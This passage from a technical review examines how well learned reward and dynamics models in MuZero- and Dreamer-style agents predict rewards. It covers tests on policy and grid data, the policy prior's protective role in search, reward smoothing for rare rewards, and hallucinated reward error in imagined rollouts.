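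The shared test set is better in this respect because it includes trajectories from the more successful agents, but it cannot include rewards that none of them found. The same planner scored 671 on cheetah_run with the real simulator, while the best learned model averaged 447 online, so the pooled data probably contain few of the fastest runs.

### Grid data and policy data in dynamics models

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compares test sets in a similar way for dynamics models. These models predict the next state, not the reward, so the results apply to reward heads only by analogy. The paper measures accuracy by log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to the true next state. The expected result is therefore a positive correlation between log-likelihood and the episode's reward.

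Lambert and colleagues calculated these correlations for 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, another running task:

| Test data | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy data | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

For cartpole, the whole-space set is a grid of 16,807 evenly spaced combinations of state and action. Accuracy on this grid was almost unrelated to performance. Half-cheetah has too many dimensions for a grid, so its set is 200,000 randomly sampled points. The most informative test set was expert data for cartpole and on-policy data for half-cheetah, so no single set was best for both.

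In another cartpole experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained models on the grid and tested them on policy data, then did the reverse. When they trained on the grid, the error on held-out grid points was still falling after 500 passes through the data. By then the error on policy data had started to rise, and it did so before the controller's reward dropped, so a tester who watched only the grid error would have missed this warning. When they trained on policy data, the error on held-out policy data kept falling while the error on the grid grew rapidly.

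A model with low error on policy data can still lead to poor control. Lambert and colleagues started with a cartpole model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without reducing the likelihood on the policy data. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. However, the test data came from the original run, and the controller using the altered model presumably visited other states.

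A bound that Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) quote in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows what such a test leaves out. Let ε_M be the model's average error on the states and actions of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_π be the largest difference, over all states, between that policy's action probabilities and those of a new policy. (Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.) If the reward function is known and no reward exceeds R_max in size, the predicted return of the new policy is wrong by at most

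√2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · (√ε_M + 2√ε_π).

More data from the old policy can reduce ε_M but not ε_π. Keeping ε_π small means staying close to the old policy, which limits how much the agent can improve.

Newer studies disagree about how well dynamics error predicts performance. *ε-WM* (2026) compares eleven models using the same planner on a control task with failing joints, and reports a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and return. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) finds that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to planning performance for models that predict their own latent states.

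*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows that a model with lower total error can do worse, depending on the task. It compares two models with total errors of 0.310 and 0.333, which both score 0.97 on the original task. In a second task, a colour signal marks which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard. The model with the lower total error predicts that signal noisily, and its score drops to 0.82, while the other model stays at 0.97.

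### Recent tests with Dreamer-style agents

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between online and offline training with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks. An active agent collected its own data, and a passive agent with different initial weights trained only on the active agent's final replay buffer. The passive agents often scored worse, and their world-model loss on their own episodes was much higher. This loss combines errors in dynamics, images, rewards and episode endings, so it does not measure the reward head's error separately.

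In the 2020 study, by contrast, the offline models usually did better than the online ones. The most likely reason is that the offline models trained on trajectories from five kinds of agent, while each passive agent trained on trajectories from one. Chen and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. Passive agents did even worse when they trained only on the later, mostly expert half of the buffer, and data from an exploring agent generally helped. On two difficult tasks, however, data collected purely for exploration led to much lower scores than task data.

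Chen and colleagues also use the difference between test sets to decide when an agent needs new data. They divide the loss on the agent's own fresh episodes by the loss on its replay buffer. Whenever this ratio exceeded 1.35, the passive agent collected 2,000 more steps. This added less than 6% to the data on average and restored the performance of the active agent.

The closest recent study of reward error itself is *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026). Smolyanskiy and Shock trained Dreamer-style models on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft softly, and planned with CEM. In many training runs, the planner's return rose and later collapsed. Smolyanskiy and Shock asked whether a tester could predict the collapse from the model and the logged data alone.

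They screened 108 statistics, including several measures of reward error, and none passed a test that corrected for the number of candidates. The best was the trend in the error of the predicted 25-step reward total. Its rank correlation with the planner's results was 0.82 in absolute value across 17 runs, but on 12 new runs it was only −0.17 for one measure of performance and −0.09 for the other. In 10 of the new runs, the reward error kept improving during training, even when the return collapsed. A strong correlation across 17 runs did not hold on new runs, which is a good reason not to rely on correlations across five models.

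Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that logged states could not reveal the problem because the collapse develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions. Rare crashes also matter a great deal in this game, and when the model simulates a crash in advance, it predicts only a small part of the penalty. They recommend briefly running the planner in the real environment.

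## MuZero's predicted rewards under its own policy and under others

Babaeizadeh et al. compared reward error between agents that differed in many ways at once. He et al. instead took one MuZero agent at a time and measured how its reward error changed as the actions moved away from its usual behaviour. This matters because MuZero's search uses the reward head to predict rewards for actions the agent has rarely taken.

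### An error summed over several steps

The test starts in a real state and fixes a sequence of h actions. Taking those actions in the environment yields the rewards r₀, r₁ and so on, with the discounted sum

v = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁.

MuZero encodes the same starting state and unrolls its model along the same actions. Its reward head outputs a prediction at each step, and these predictions have the discounted sum

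v̂ = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r̂ₕ₋₁.

The error for the sequence is |v − v̂|. He et al. call it the value prediction error, but it does not use MuZero's value network. Both v and v̂ are sums of only rewards over h steps, so the error tests the reward head on unrolled hidden states.

As with any imagined state, the error combines the reward head's mistakes with those of the dynamics model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that if a wrong dynamics model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some wrong reward function ranks them in that same order under the true dynamics. A tester therefore cannot tell from an agent's choices which kind of mistake is to blame. The tester could get closer to the head's own error by encoding the real observation at every step and predicting only the next reward.

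Errors within a sequence can also cancel. Suppose the head predicts a reward of 1 one step too early. The prediction is wrong at two steps, but with a discount of 0.997 the sum is off by only 0.003. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) measured the error at each step instead and found regular spikes in Pong, which they attribute to mistimed predictions like this one. For a planner that compares totals, the sum is arguably the better measure.

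For a whole policy, He and colleagues average v − v̂ over the sequences the policy might take before taking the absolute value. Overestimates on some sequences can cancel underestimates on others, so their results for whole policies may understate the errors in individual predictions.

### Error rises as actions become less likely

He and colleagues published a first version in 2023 and a revised one in 2024. The revised version uses these agents:

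| Environment | Agents | Steps unrolled in training | Length of tested sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Atari Breakout | 20 | 5 | 4 |

(The text gives 20 agents for Breakout, although the list of settings shows only ten random seeds. The first version had ten agents with less training.)

Cart Pole has two actions and the other two environments have four, so each state has 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the others. He and colleagues sampled states from the agent's behaviour policy, which uses the search. For each state, they computed the error of every sequence and the probability that the behaviour policy would choose it. They then sorted the sequences by probability and averaged the errors at each rank over states and agents.

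In all three environments, the error rose as the sequences became less likely. The tested sequences are shorter than the ones MuZero unrolls in training, so predicting too far ahead does not by itself explain the error. The natural explanation, which He and colleagues favour, is a lack of data on unusual actions. But unusual actions are also more likely to drop the pole or crash the lander, and those outcomes may be harder to predict even with plenty of data, so the rise in error does not distinguish between the two explanations.

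The model was accurate only over short horizons, even for the agent's own policy, and its error grew steadily with the number of steps. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises the error in the predicted value of the behaviour policy, but this guarantee does not extend to policies the agent has never run.

Every sequence in the ranking test begins in a familiar state and departs from it by at most eight unusual actions. Guei and colleagues tested less familiar states. They ran fully trained models on 500 games from the end of training and 500 from its beginning, when the agent still played badly. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, they measured the squared reward error at each step, along with errors in images, hidden states, policies and values. The errors were generally larger on the early games, even though the models had also been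 trained to reconstruct the screen and to keep predicted hidden states close to encoded ones.

### Models and policies from different stages of training

Many of the 256 sequences are ones no sensible policy would choose, and if the model were wrong only about those, its errors might not matter much. He and colleagues therefore ran a second test on policies the agent had used during training. They saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the behaviour policy from another. The starting states came from the policy at the same stage as the model.

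Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies, which were better. He and colleagues argue that this limits planning, since a search cannot find a good policy if the model does not predict that it is good. The underestimate of room B in the three-room example limited planning in this way. However, the test measures only the size of the error, so it does not show whether the early models' predictions for later policies were too low or too high.

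In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, later models also became less accurate on early policies. In the first version's Breakout agents, however, later models still evaluated early policies well. He et al. suggest three reasons. The early policies often earned no reward, which is easy to predict. The agents were still at an early stage of learning and may not have specialised yet. The Breakout agents also never deleted anything from their replay buffer, so they kept training on old behaviour, whereas the buffer in the other two environments held only 500 games.

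The revised version repeats the test over 50 steps instead of 5 or 10. The errors are much larger, and in all three environments models generally match poorly with policies from other stages.

The growing error on early policies does not establish semantic drift, in which the head's output gradually stops meaning reward. Each model starts from its own set of states, so its errors are not directly comparable with another model's. A head that had become less precise about old situations would also produce the same result as one that now computes something different. Testing for drift would require running successive checkpoints on one fixed set of states and actions, and separating the head's errors from those of the dynamics.

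In a side experiment on Breakout, reported in the first version of the paper, He and colleagues also took the starting states from the policy under evaluation, so that different models were tested from the same states. Later models evaluated later policies more accurately than earlier models did, and they stayed accurate on the early policies. This is mild evidence against forgetting, but only for agents that kept all their data.

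### How the policy prior protects the search

If MuZero's model is so unreliable on unfamiliar actions, a search that tries many actions should run into trouble. The policy network largely prevents this. At each point in the search tree, it supplies a prior, which is a probability for each action, and the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average return the search has found for action a, P(a) is its prior probability, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that point. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly.

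Suppose there are two actions. One has a prior of 0.99 and an average return of 0.6. The other has a prior of 0.01, and its estimate starts at 0 because the search has not tried it yet. If the search begins with the favoured action, it will not try the other until about 2,200 simulations have passed. With equal priors, it tries both within four simulations. MuZero normally runs 50 simulations per move in Atari, so if the model wrongly predicts a huge reward behind the unlikely action, the search never finds out. (During training, MuZero adds noise to the prior for the first move, so the search does sometimes try unlikely first actions.)

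To see how much the prior matters, He and colleagues ran the search both with it and with the same prior probability for every action. They also replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model, so the search depended only on the model's predicted rewards. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the true environment in place of the learned model.

In Cart Pole, search with the learned model but without the prior worked to some extent, but extra simulations soon stopped helping, whereas they continued to help with the true environment. When the prior was added, search with the learned model improved on the policy network's own choices, though by less than search with the true environment did.

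In Lunar Lander, search without the prior failed, and longer training did not help, even though it reduced the model's error on the agent's own policy. This is the study's clearest sign that low on-policy error is not enough for planning. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, constructs a similar case, in which an agent predicts its own policy's outcomes exactly and still chooses an option that is worse by 2/5. But the Lunar Lander searches were only four steps deep, and late in training, even search with the true environment could not improve on the policy network at that depth. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of removing the prior than about how much planning could have gained.

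Search without the prior also failed for the revised version's Breakout agents. The first version's less-trained agents benefited somewhat from it, but far less than from searching in the true game. Even with the prior, search in the learned model could not beat the policy network. Looking further ahead helped in the true game but hurt in the learned model.

The prior would speed up any search, whether or not the model is accurate. If that were its only contribution, its advantage should shrink as the number of simulations grows. The advantage did shrink with the true environment. With the learned model, except in Breakout, it was larger and showed little sign of shrinking. He and colleagues conclude that the prior also keeps the search away from actions on which the model is wrong. The dissertation *Exploring Learned Abstract Models For Efficient Planning and Learning* (He, 2025) describes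 this as a dual role and suggests that it contributes to MuZero's strong results. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments did not measure the reward error on the branches that each search visited.

The full agents, with their priors and value networks, came close to the best possible scores in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although the same kind of model had failed in Lunar Lander without the prior. The wrong predictions are still in the network, but they rarely affect a decision because a trained agent starts each search in a familiar state, mostly considers familiar actions, and uses its value network to replace all the rewards beyond the last searched step.

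Changing the search can weaken the protection. Guei and colleagues found that scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search used thousands of simulations per move. They suspect that accumulated errors in the predicted values are the cause. Another reason may be that, under the formula, a very large search eventually tries even actions to which the prior gives a low probability. Pong scores did not change, and play improved in Go and Gomoku, but MuZero predicts no rewards in board games.

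Guei and colleagues offer another explanation for MuZero's robustness. The search averages many predictions, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They saw this in Go, where averages over many steps were much more accurate than single values. In Pong, averaging made little difference because the errors mostly had the same sign. Averaging cannot correct a reward that the model consistently overestimates. Standard tree search also does not account for the model's uncertainty, as Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

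Newer planners restrict the search on purpose. In *Back on Track* (2026), a robot's planner samples candidate actions around the one its existing policy would take, and follows patterns found in the collected data. The paper reports that this makes the planner exploit model errors less but does not eliminate the problem. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the model's error for a planner that chooses among short chunks of behaviour. On the planner's first candidates, the error is at most the model's error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the candidates and the data. The bound stops applying once the planner refines its candidates by searching for whatever the model rates highly.

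A prior that keeps the search away from overestimated actions also keeps it away from good actions that the agent has never learned to take.

### When good coverage is not enough

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows that more varied data may not solve the problem, because MuZero's kind of loss can miss an error even when the data cover every real state and action well. Jiang studies a simplified loss that compares only predicted and observed rewards along a sequence of actions, without MuZero's value and policy losses.

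In a hypothetical corridor with H doors in a row, the agent goes left or right at each door, and both ways lead to the same next door. Only the choice at the last door affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right.

A model wrongly treats every history of choices as a different place, so its corridor branches like a tree. It predicts the correct reward for every sequence of choices except going right at every door, for which it predicts 100 when the true reward is 0.

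The training data come from an agent that chooses at random. With 20 doors, it goes right every time in about one episode in a million, so a dataset of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of containing that sequence. Without it, the faulty model fits the data perfectly and has the same loss as the true model. Some of MuZero's unrolls start partway down the corridor, but these do not help because they begin from an observed state, which the faulty model does not treat as the start of a history of only right moves.

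A planner that trusts the faulty model goes right at every door. It expects 100 and gets 0, when it could have had 1.

Yet by the usual standard, the data cover this policy well. The policy always goes right, and the random episodes go right half the time at each door, so the density ratio is only 2. If the model's prediction depended only on the current door, a ratio that low would guarantee that a small error on the data meant a small error under the policy. But the prediction depends on the whole history, and for whole histories the ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million. The average error over random episodes is 100/2²⁰, about 0.0001, and multiplying it by this ratio gives the full error of 100.

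The data arguably don't cover this situation, because they contain almost none of the states the model imagines. Jiang accepts this objection as reasonable but notes that other losses succeed with the same data. A loss that compares predicted and observed next states would expose the faulty model almost at once, because the real corridor never branches. Jiang also suggests measuring coverage by the states the policy visits inside the learned model. In the corridor, the all-right policy visits imagined states that are missing from the data, so this check reveals the problem before anyone runs the policy.

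Suwandi measures coverage over full histories. For an idealised predictor, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most the probability that the policy enters a badly covered branch, plus a term that shrinks as the training error falls. In the corridor, the all-right policy is certain to enter such a branch, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error.

The corridor is an extreme case, and an agent that collects its own data would correct the error after one episode that returned less reward than predicted. MuZero also unrolls only five steps in training. With two actions, there are 32 possible five-step action sequences, so random data would soon include them all. But a game that uses all 18 Atari actions has nearly 1.9 million, and most of them will never appear in the data.

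### Random environments

All three of He and colleagues' environments are deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always have the same result, and a policy amounts to a set of action sequences with probabilities. This no longer holds in stochastic environments, where Jiang's other counterexample shows that a wrong model can have a lower loss than the correct one, even with unlimited data.

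The agent makes a first move that has no effect on what follows, and lands in state A or C with equal probability. It then goes left or right. In A, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. An agent that chooses based on its state can always get the reward of 1.

We compute the true model's loss by sampling a state from the model and comparing its reward with the one in the data. The sampled state matches the real one only half the time. Otherwise, the predicted reward is off by 1, so the expected squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that always predicts a third state, B, where both directions give a reward of 1/2, is always off by 1/2, so its squared error is 1/4. The wrong model therefore has the lower loss, even though it values the best policy at 1/2 instead of 1.

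The measure used by He and colleagues would also have trouble detecting this error. The true expected reward for any fixed sequence of actions is 1/2, so the wrong model predicts every sequence correctly on average. It is wrong only about policies that choose actions based on observations. A version of their test for random environments would need to evaluate such policies directly.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace a closely related problem in predicted values to an extra term in the loss. When a model samples its predictions at random, the loss includes the variance of those predictions, so training favours models with too little randomness. In Jiang's example, this variance adds 1/4 to the true model's loss. Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance from several samples and subtract it. With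 a MuZero-style loss, this correction clearly improved control of a simulated humanoid but made less difference for a simulated dog. Standard MuZero avoids this bias because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict expected values correctly one step ahead, even when the environment is random.

Predicting rewards does provably work in some settings. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and costs (negative rewards) that are quadratic in the state and the controls. They prove that a method resembling MuZero's can learn a nearly optimal controller from a single long run with random controls. The quadratic structure matters because a quadratic function has a limited number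 of coefficients, so a model that fits the common situations cannot also predict a false reward of 100 on one rare sequence.

Tian and colleagues found a weakness in learning the dynamics from costs alone. Rotating the hidden state can leave the predicted cost unchanged, so a model trained to predict one step ahead may get the next cost right while its new hidden state is rotated relative to the one the encoder would produce. They recommend training over several steps, as MuZero does, or explicitly aligning the two states.

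## Dreamer agents, rare rewards and imagined states

Suppose one step in 1,000 gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. A reward head that always predicts 0 misses every reward, but its mean error is only 0.001. A head that predicts each reward in full but one step late is wrong at two steps instead of one, so its mean error is 0.002. The first head has the lower error even though it is useless, while the second head's delay would barely affect an agent that adds up rewards over many steps.

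Dreamer agents are especially vulnerable to this problem because their actor learns only from predicted rewards. If the reward head fails to predict a reward, the actor gets no training signal to seek it, even if the agent has collected that reward many times.

### How DreamerV3 missed rare rewards

Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2024), in *DreamSmooth*, looked for rewards that DreamerV3 missed on four tasks. In RoboDesk, a robot arm must push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. The agent gets a reward of 300 for each success, plus roughly 0 to 10 per step for getting closer. In the other tasks, a robotic hand turns a block, a wheel loader dumps rocks into a truck, and a player in the Minecraft-like game Crafter collects and makes things.

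Plots of evaluation episodes showed that the reward head missed many of the large rewards on all four tasks, and the agents' failures matched these misses. In RoboDesk, the head did not reliably detect the completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. In the loader task, the head missed the reward for dumping rocks inside the truck, and the agent often dropped them outside. This match does not establish whether the missed rewards caused the failures or the reverse, since an agent that rarely finishes the second task also gives its head few examples of it.

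Timing is part of the difficulty. The RoboDesk reward arrives only on the step when the block first touches the bin, and the camera images just before and after look almost the same. Lee and colleagues argue that squared error then favours predicting nothing, because a mistimed prediction costs more than a missing one. That is true, but a head has a third option. Suppose a reward of 1 falls on one of five steps that the head cannot tell apart. The expected total errors over the five steps are:

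| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on every step | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 on one guessed step | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 on every step | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Under squared error, spreading the reward out gives a slightly lower loss than predicting no reward. Under absolute error, predicting no reward gives the lower loss, and RoboDesk performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues trained heads this way.

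Compression may explain more of the missed rewards. In their comparison of loss functions, Lee and colleagues trained the heads on rewards compressed with a logarithm. If a reward of 300 falls on one of five indistinguishable steps, even a head that fully minimises squared error on the compressed scale outputs the average of the compressed reward and four zeros at each step. That average decompresses to about 2, so the predictions total about 11 instead of 300.

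Lee and colleagues found less support for two other explanations. Making half of the training sequences contain a rare reward helped on RoboDesk, but less than their proposed remedy. Enlarging the head from four layers of 768 units to six of 1,280 made almost no difference.

### Smoothing the rewards

Their remedy is to spread each reward over neighbouring steps before storing the episode. The smoothed reward is

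r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ · rₜ₊ᵢ, with Σᵢ fᵢ = 1,

so the total stays the same apart from discounting. The head trains only on smoothed rewards. With the Gaussian weights that Lee and colleagues used, a reward of 300 becomes a bump about 40 high. In the five-step example, the head's output is then about 32 per step, close to the true average of the smoothed rewards, because the compressed targets no longer jump between zero and a large number.

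Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved DreamerV3 on RoboDesk, the hand task and earthmoving. Lee and colleagues changed only the rewards that the agent learned from, so these improvements are much better evidence that poor reward prediction had held the agents back than the matching failures are. However, they ran only three seeds per method. Smoothing made little difference on standard control tasks and Atari games, where DreamerV3 had no particular trouble predicting rewards.

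In Crafter, by contrast, Gaussian and uniform smoothing lowered the agent's score, even though smoothing raised the share of rewards the head predicted for 15 of 19 kinds of reward. Lee and colleagues counted a reward as predicted if the head predicted more than half of its value at the exact step when it arrived. This measure favors the smoothed head, which has to reach only half of the smoothed reward, or about 0.07 for an isolated reward of 1. It also ignores false alarms, so a head that predicted 1 everywhere would get a perfect rate.

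The lower score is probably due to false positives. Smoothing over future rewards requires the head to predict a reward before the agent has earned it, and in Crafter, heads trained this way often predicted rewards that never came. When Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of uniform smoothing, the agent scored best with only past rewards, worse with both past and future rewards, and worst with only future rewards. In theory, smoothing over past rewards also leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the discounting is suitable.

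Smoothing makes a reward head harder to test because the head no longer predicts the environment's immediate reward. If rewards are smoothed uniformly over nine steps, a head that fits them exactly predicts 1/9 on each of the nine steps around a reward of 1. Measured against the original rewards, its total absolute error is 1.78, with 8/9 from the rewarded step and 8/9 from the other eight combined. A head that always predicts 0 has a total error of 1. The tester should therefore compare predictions with smoothed rewards, or compare totals over a window that covers all nine steps. Either way, the smoothed head's error is 0, while the error of the head that always predicts 0 is still 1.

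A later comparison suggests that the method has limits. *SLOPE* (2026), which proposes a rival way of handling rare rewards, added smoothing to the model-based agent MoDem on simulated robot-arm tasks and found no significant gain. Those tasks have only sparse rewards, whereas RoboDesk, the hand task and earthmoving also reward partial progress. Smoothing can make rewards easier to predict once the agent has found them, but it doesn't help the agent find them.

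### When the latent state is wrong

The reward head's errors discussed so far occur on latent states informed by real observations. But the actor trains on imagined states, where even an accurate head can predict the wrong reward because the state it receives is wrong.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* bounds how fast the distance between an imagined state and the correct one can grow. If each model step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies any existing error by at most L, the distance after k steps is at most

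δ · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

After DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps, this is about 5δ for L = 0.8, 15δ for L = 1 and 72δ for L = 1.2. A small difference in how much the model shrinks or amplifies existing errors therefore changes the result greatly.

These are worst cases, and real errors are usually much smaller. Timor and colleagues derive a related bound that separates the effects of reward errors and dynamics errors on a policy's return. It held in all 525 simulated cases they checked, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual error. Such bounds are better for seeing where errors come from than for predicting their size.

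A card-matching experiment in *Perception into Imagination* shows the effect of wrong states when the reward rule is exact. Policies learned entirely from imagined games, in which a simulator applied the real rules and rewards. In one version, the simulator kept the cards the player had already seen. In the other, it redrew them at random, which gave the policy the wrong consequences to learn from. When the policies then played the real game, their average return over three seeds was 0.44 with the remembered cards and 0.12 with the redrawn ones, compared with 0.53 for policies trained in the real game.

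### Hallucinated reward error

A model can also generate a state that could never occur, for which the correct reward is undefined. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a small shooting game. Firing a bullet gives a reward of −1, hitting a target in the middle gives 20, and hitting it elsewhere gives 10. The game shows a different explosion for each kind of hit. The learned model predicts each pixel from a patch of the previous image that is too small to include both the top of a target and the bullet beneath it. As a result, the model draws a malformed explosion when a bullet hits.

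Data from the real game cannot determine the reward for this image, because the real game never produces it. A perfect hand-written reward function, which checks for the proper explosion, would return 0. A reward of 20 would be better for planning, because the same shot in the real game hits the middle of the target.

Talvitie therefore runs the model and the environment side by side. Both start in the same state and take the same actions. Let sₜ be the real state at step t and zₜ the imagined one. The hallucinated reward error is

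Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|,

where R is the true reward and R̂ is the head's prediction. If the head assigns 20 to the malformed explosion, the error at that step is zero, even though the image is wrong. An error in the background has no effect either, provided it does not change the predicted reward.

Talvitie proves that this quantity limits the error in the predicted return of the policy used for the rollouts. More conventional bounds add the reward error on real states to a penalty for every wrong imagined state, assuming that each one causes the worst possible reward error. The hallucinated error is never larger than such a bound and is often much smaller.

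The proof requires a deterministic environment and a "blind" policy, whose actions do not depend on the state it has reached. A policy that responded to the state might turn left in the model and right in the environment, and the two runs would no longer be comparable. The choice of starting states still matters. In Talvitie's bound on regret, half the weight falls on states the planner's own policy visits, and much of the rest falls on states a good comparison policy visits.

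Rare rewards cause the same problem here as before, because the formula takes the absolute error at each step. The MuZero test by He and colleagues avoids this by comparing total rewards.

Talvitie also used the idea in training, teaching the head to predict the real reward at each step from the imagined state at that step. The planner tried each action in the model, followed it with random moves, and chose the action with the best average return. Planning with the flawed pixel model failed when it used the programmer's perfect reward function. It also did poorly with a head trained only on real states, even when the dynamics model had learned to correct for its own earlier errors. Combining that dynamics model with a head trained on imagined states gave results comparable to planning with a perfect model.

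This kind of training can go wrong if an imagined state looks like a real one with a different reward. Suppose a ball lands in a cup, but the model imagines it landing beside the cup. Training the head to predict a reward of 1 for the imagined state also teaches it to predict a reward of 1 for real misses. The malformed explosion doesn't cause this problem because nothing in the real game looks like it.

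### Overestimated rewards in Dreamer rollouts

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, made a similar comparison with Dreamer-type agents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained five agents per task and ran 1,000 50-step rollouts with each. They executed the same actions in the simulator and subtracted the real reward from the predicted one at every step.

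The predicted rewards were accurate when the model received a new observation before each one-step prediction, but systematically too high when it ran without observations, as it does while the actor trains. This suggests that most of the error came from the imagined states rather than from the head's performance on ordinary ones.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's rollouts tend to return to familiar latent states. By the end of training, many familiar states come from an agent that performs well, so they have high rewards. An imagined rollout may then show a stumbling walker recovering when the real one has fallen. Disagreement among an ensemble of models, a common warning sign, also faded as the rollouts returned to familiar states. The evidence for this tendency comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations,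 not definitive findings.

Part of the overestimate may come from the test itself. In the rollouts without observations, the policy chose its actions in response to imagined states. The simulator then executed those actions without letting the policy react to the simulator's actual states. A walker that replays a fixed series of movements can fall after a tiny deviation, although the same policy would have kept its balance if it had seen the deviation. The measured error is therefore a fair measure of how well the model predicts the outcome of that series of actions, but it may exaggerate the error in the policy's expected return. Talvitie's condition that the policy be blind excludes this case.

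The rollouts were also more than three times as long as DreamerV3's usual 15 imagined steps, and the agents lacked several of DreamerV3's other changes. The size of the bias could therefore differ in a full DreamerV3 agent.

### Training the head on imagined states

*Perception into Imagination* applies a form of Talvitie's idea to DreamerV3. Its main experiments use mazes in which the agent must repeatedly find a requested object. The object is often out of view, so the agent keeps a memory of where it last saw the object, including direction and distance. The agent updates this memory as it imagines moving. If it imagines turning right, for example, the object's remembered direction shifts to the left.

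The extra training starts from every fourth step of a replayed sequence. From each one, the model runs forward for up to 15 steps using the recorded actions but receiving no further observations. The head predicts a reward from each imagined state, and the loss compares this prediction with the reward recorded at the same step. The replayed episode supplies the real data for this comparison, so the method needs no new interaction with the environment.

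This loss is called open-loop because the model receives no corrections along the way. It updates only the head, which learns to predict rewards from the model's imperfect states without improving those states. Training also keeps the usual loss on observation-informed states, which should limit the risk that the head learns false rewards for real situations.

The experiments separate the effect of this loss from the effect of giving the head access to the memory. In the baseline, the actor and critic already use the memory directly, but the head does not. The table gives the change in return from adding the open-loop loss, and then the further change from also giving the memory to the head:

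| Task | Pairs of runs | Open-loop loss, halfway | Open-loop loss, end | Memory for the head, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Maze 9×9 | 12 | −1.58 | +0.57 | +5.51 |
| Memory Maze 13×13 | 6 | −8.30 | −4.39 | +11.39 |
| MiniWorld 9×9 | 12 | +5.50 | +2.74 | +1.00 |

The 95% intervals for −1.58, +0.57 and +1.00 include zero. At the end of training, the open-loop loss alone therefore had no clear effect on the small Memory Maze, hurt performance on the large one and helped in MiniWorld, a maze with different graphics and movement. On the large maze, the run with the loss did worse in all six pairs, and the average return fell from 23.37 to 18.98. Adding the memory to the head then raised the average to 30.37.

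The paper does not explain why the loss did harm on its own, but the head may have lacked the information to benefit from it. If the imagined latent state no longer shows where the object is, the best prediction is an average over the places where it could be. A head trained to make that prediction gives similar rewards for walking towards the object and away from it, so the actor learns little from the difference. A larger maze would make this worse, and access to the memory would fix it. However, the gain in MiniWorld shows that this cannot be the full explanation.

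### Testing whether the head anticipates a reward

*Perception into Imagination* measures how well each head anticipates the agent's arrival at an object, to see whether the memory had changed the reward predictions themselves. The model processes the real observations in a recorded episode up to some point, then imagines the next 15 steps using the recorded actions but no further observations. The test repeats this four times and averages the predicted rewards.

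If the first real reward arrives at step k, the test adds up the head's predictions for steps k − 1, k and k + 1, then subtracts what the head typically predicts over three steps with no arrival. A perfect head scores 1 when the reward is 1, and so does a head that predicts the reward one step late. A head that always predicts 0 or always predicts 1 scores 0, because the sum equals the amount subtracted. The score therefore avoids both of the problems with average error described at the start of this section, and it penalises the false alarms that the Crafter measure missed. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability or an accuracy.

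The test also gives equal weight to arrivals in steps 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, so that easy predictions of nearby rewards cannot dominate. It separates objects in view from objects that the agent can only remember. Every head receives the same recorded histories. Half the weight goes to histories from an agent whose head has the memory and half to histories from an agent whose head lacks it, so that the result doesn't depend on one agent's behavior alone.

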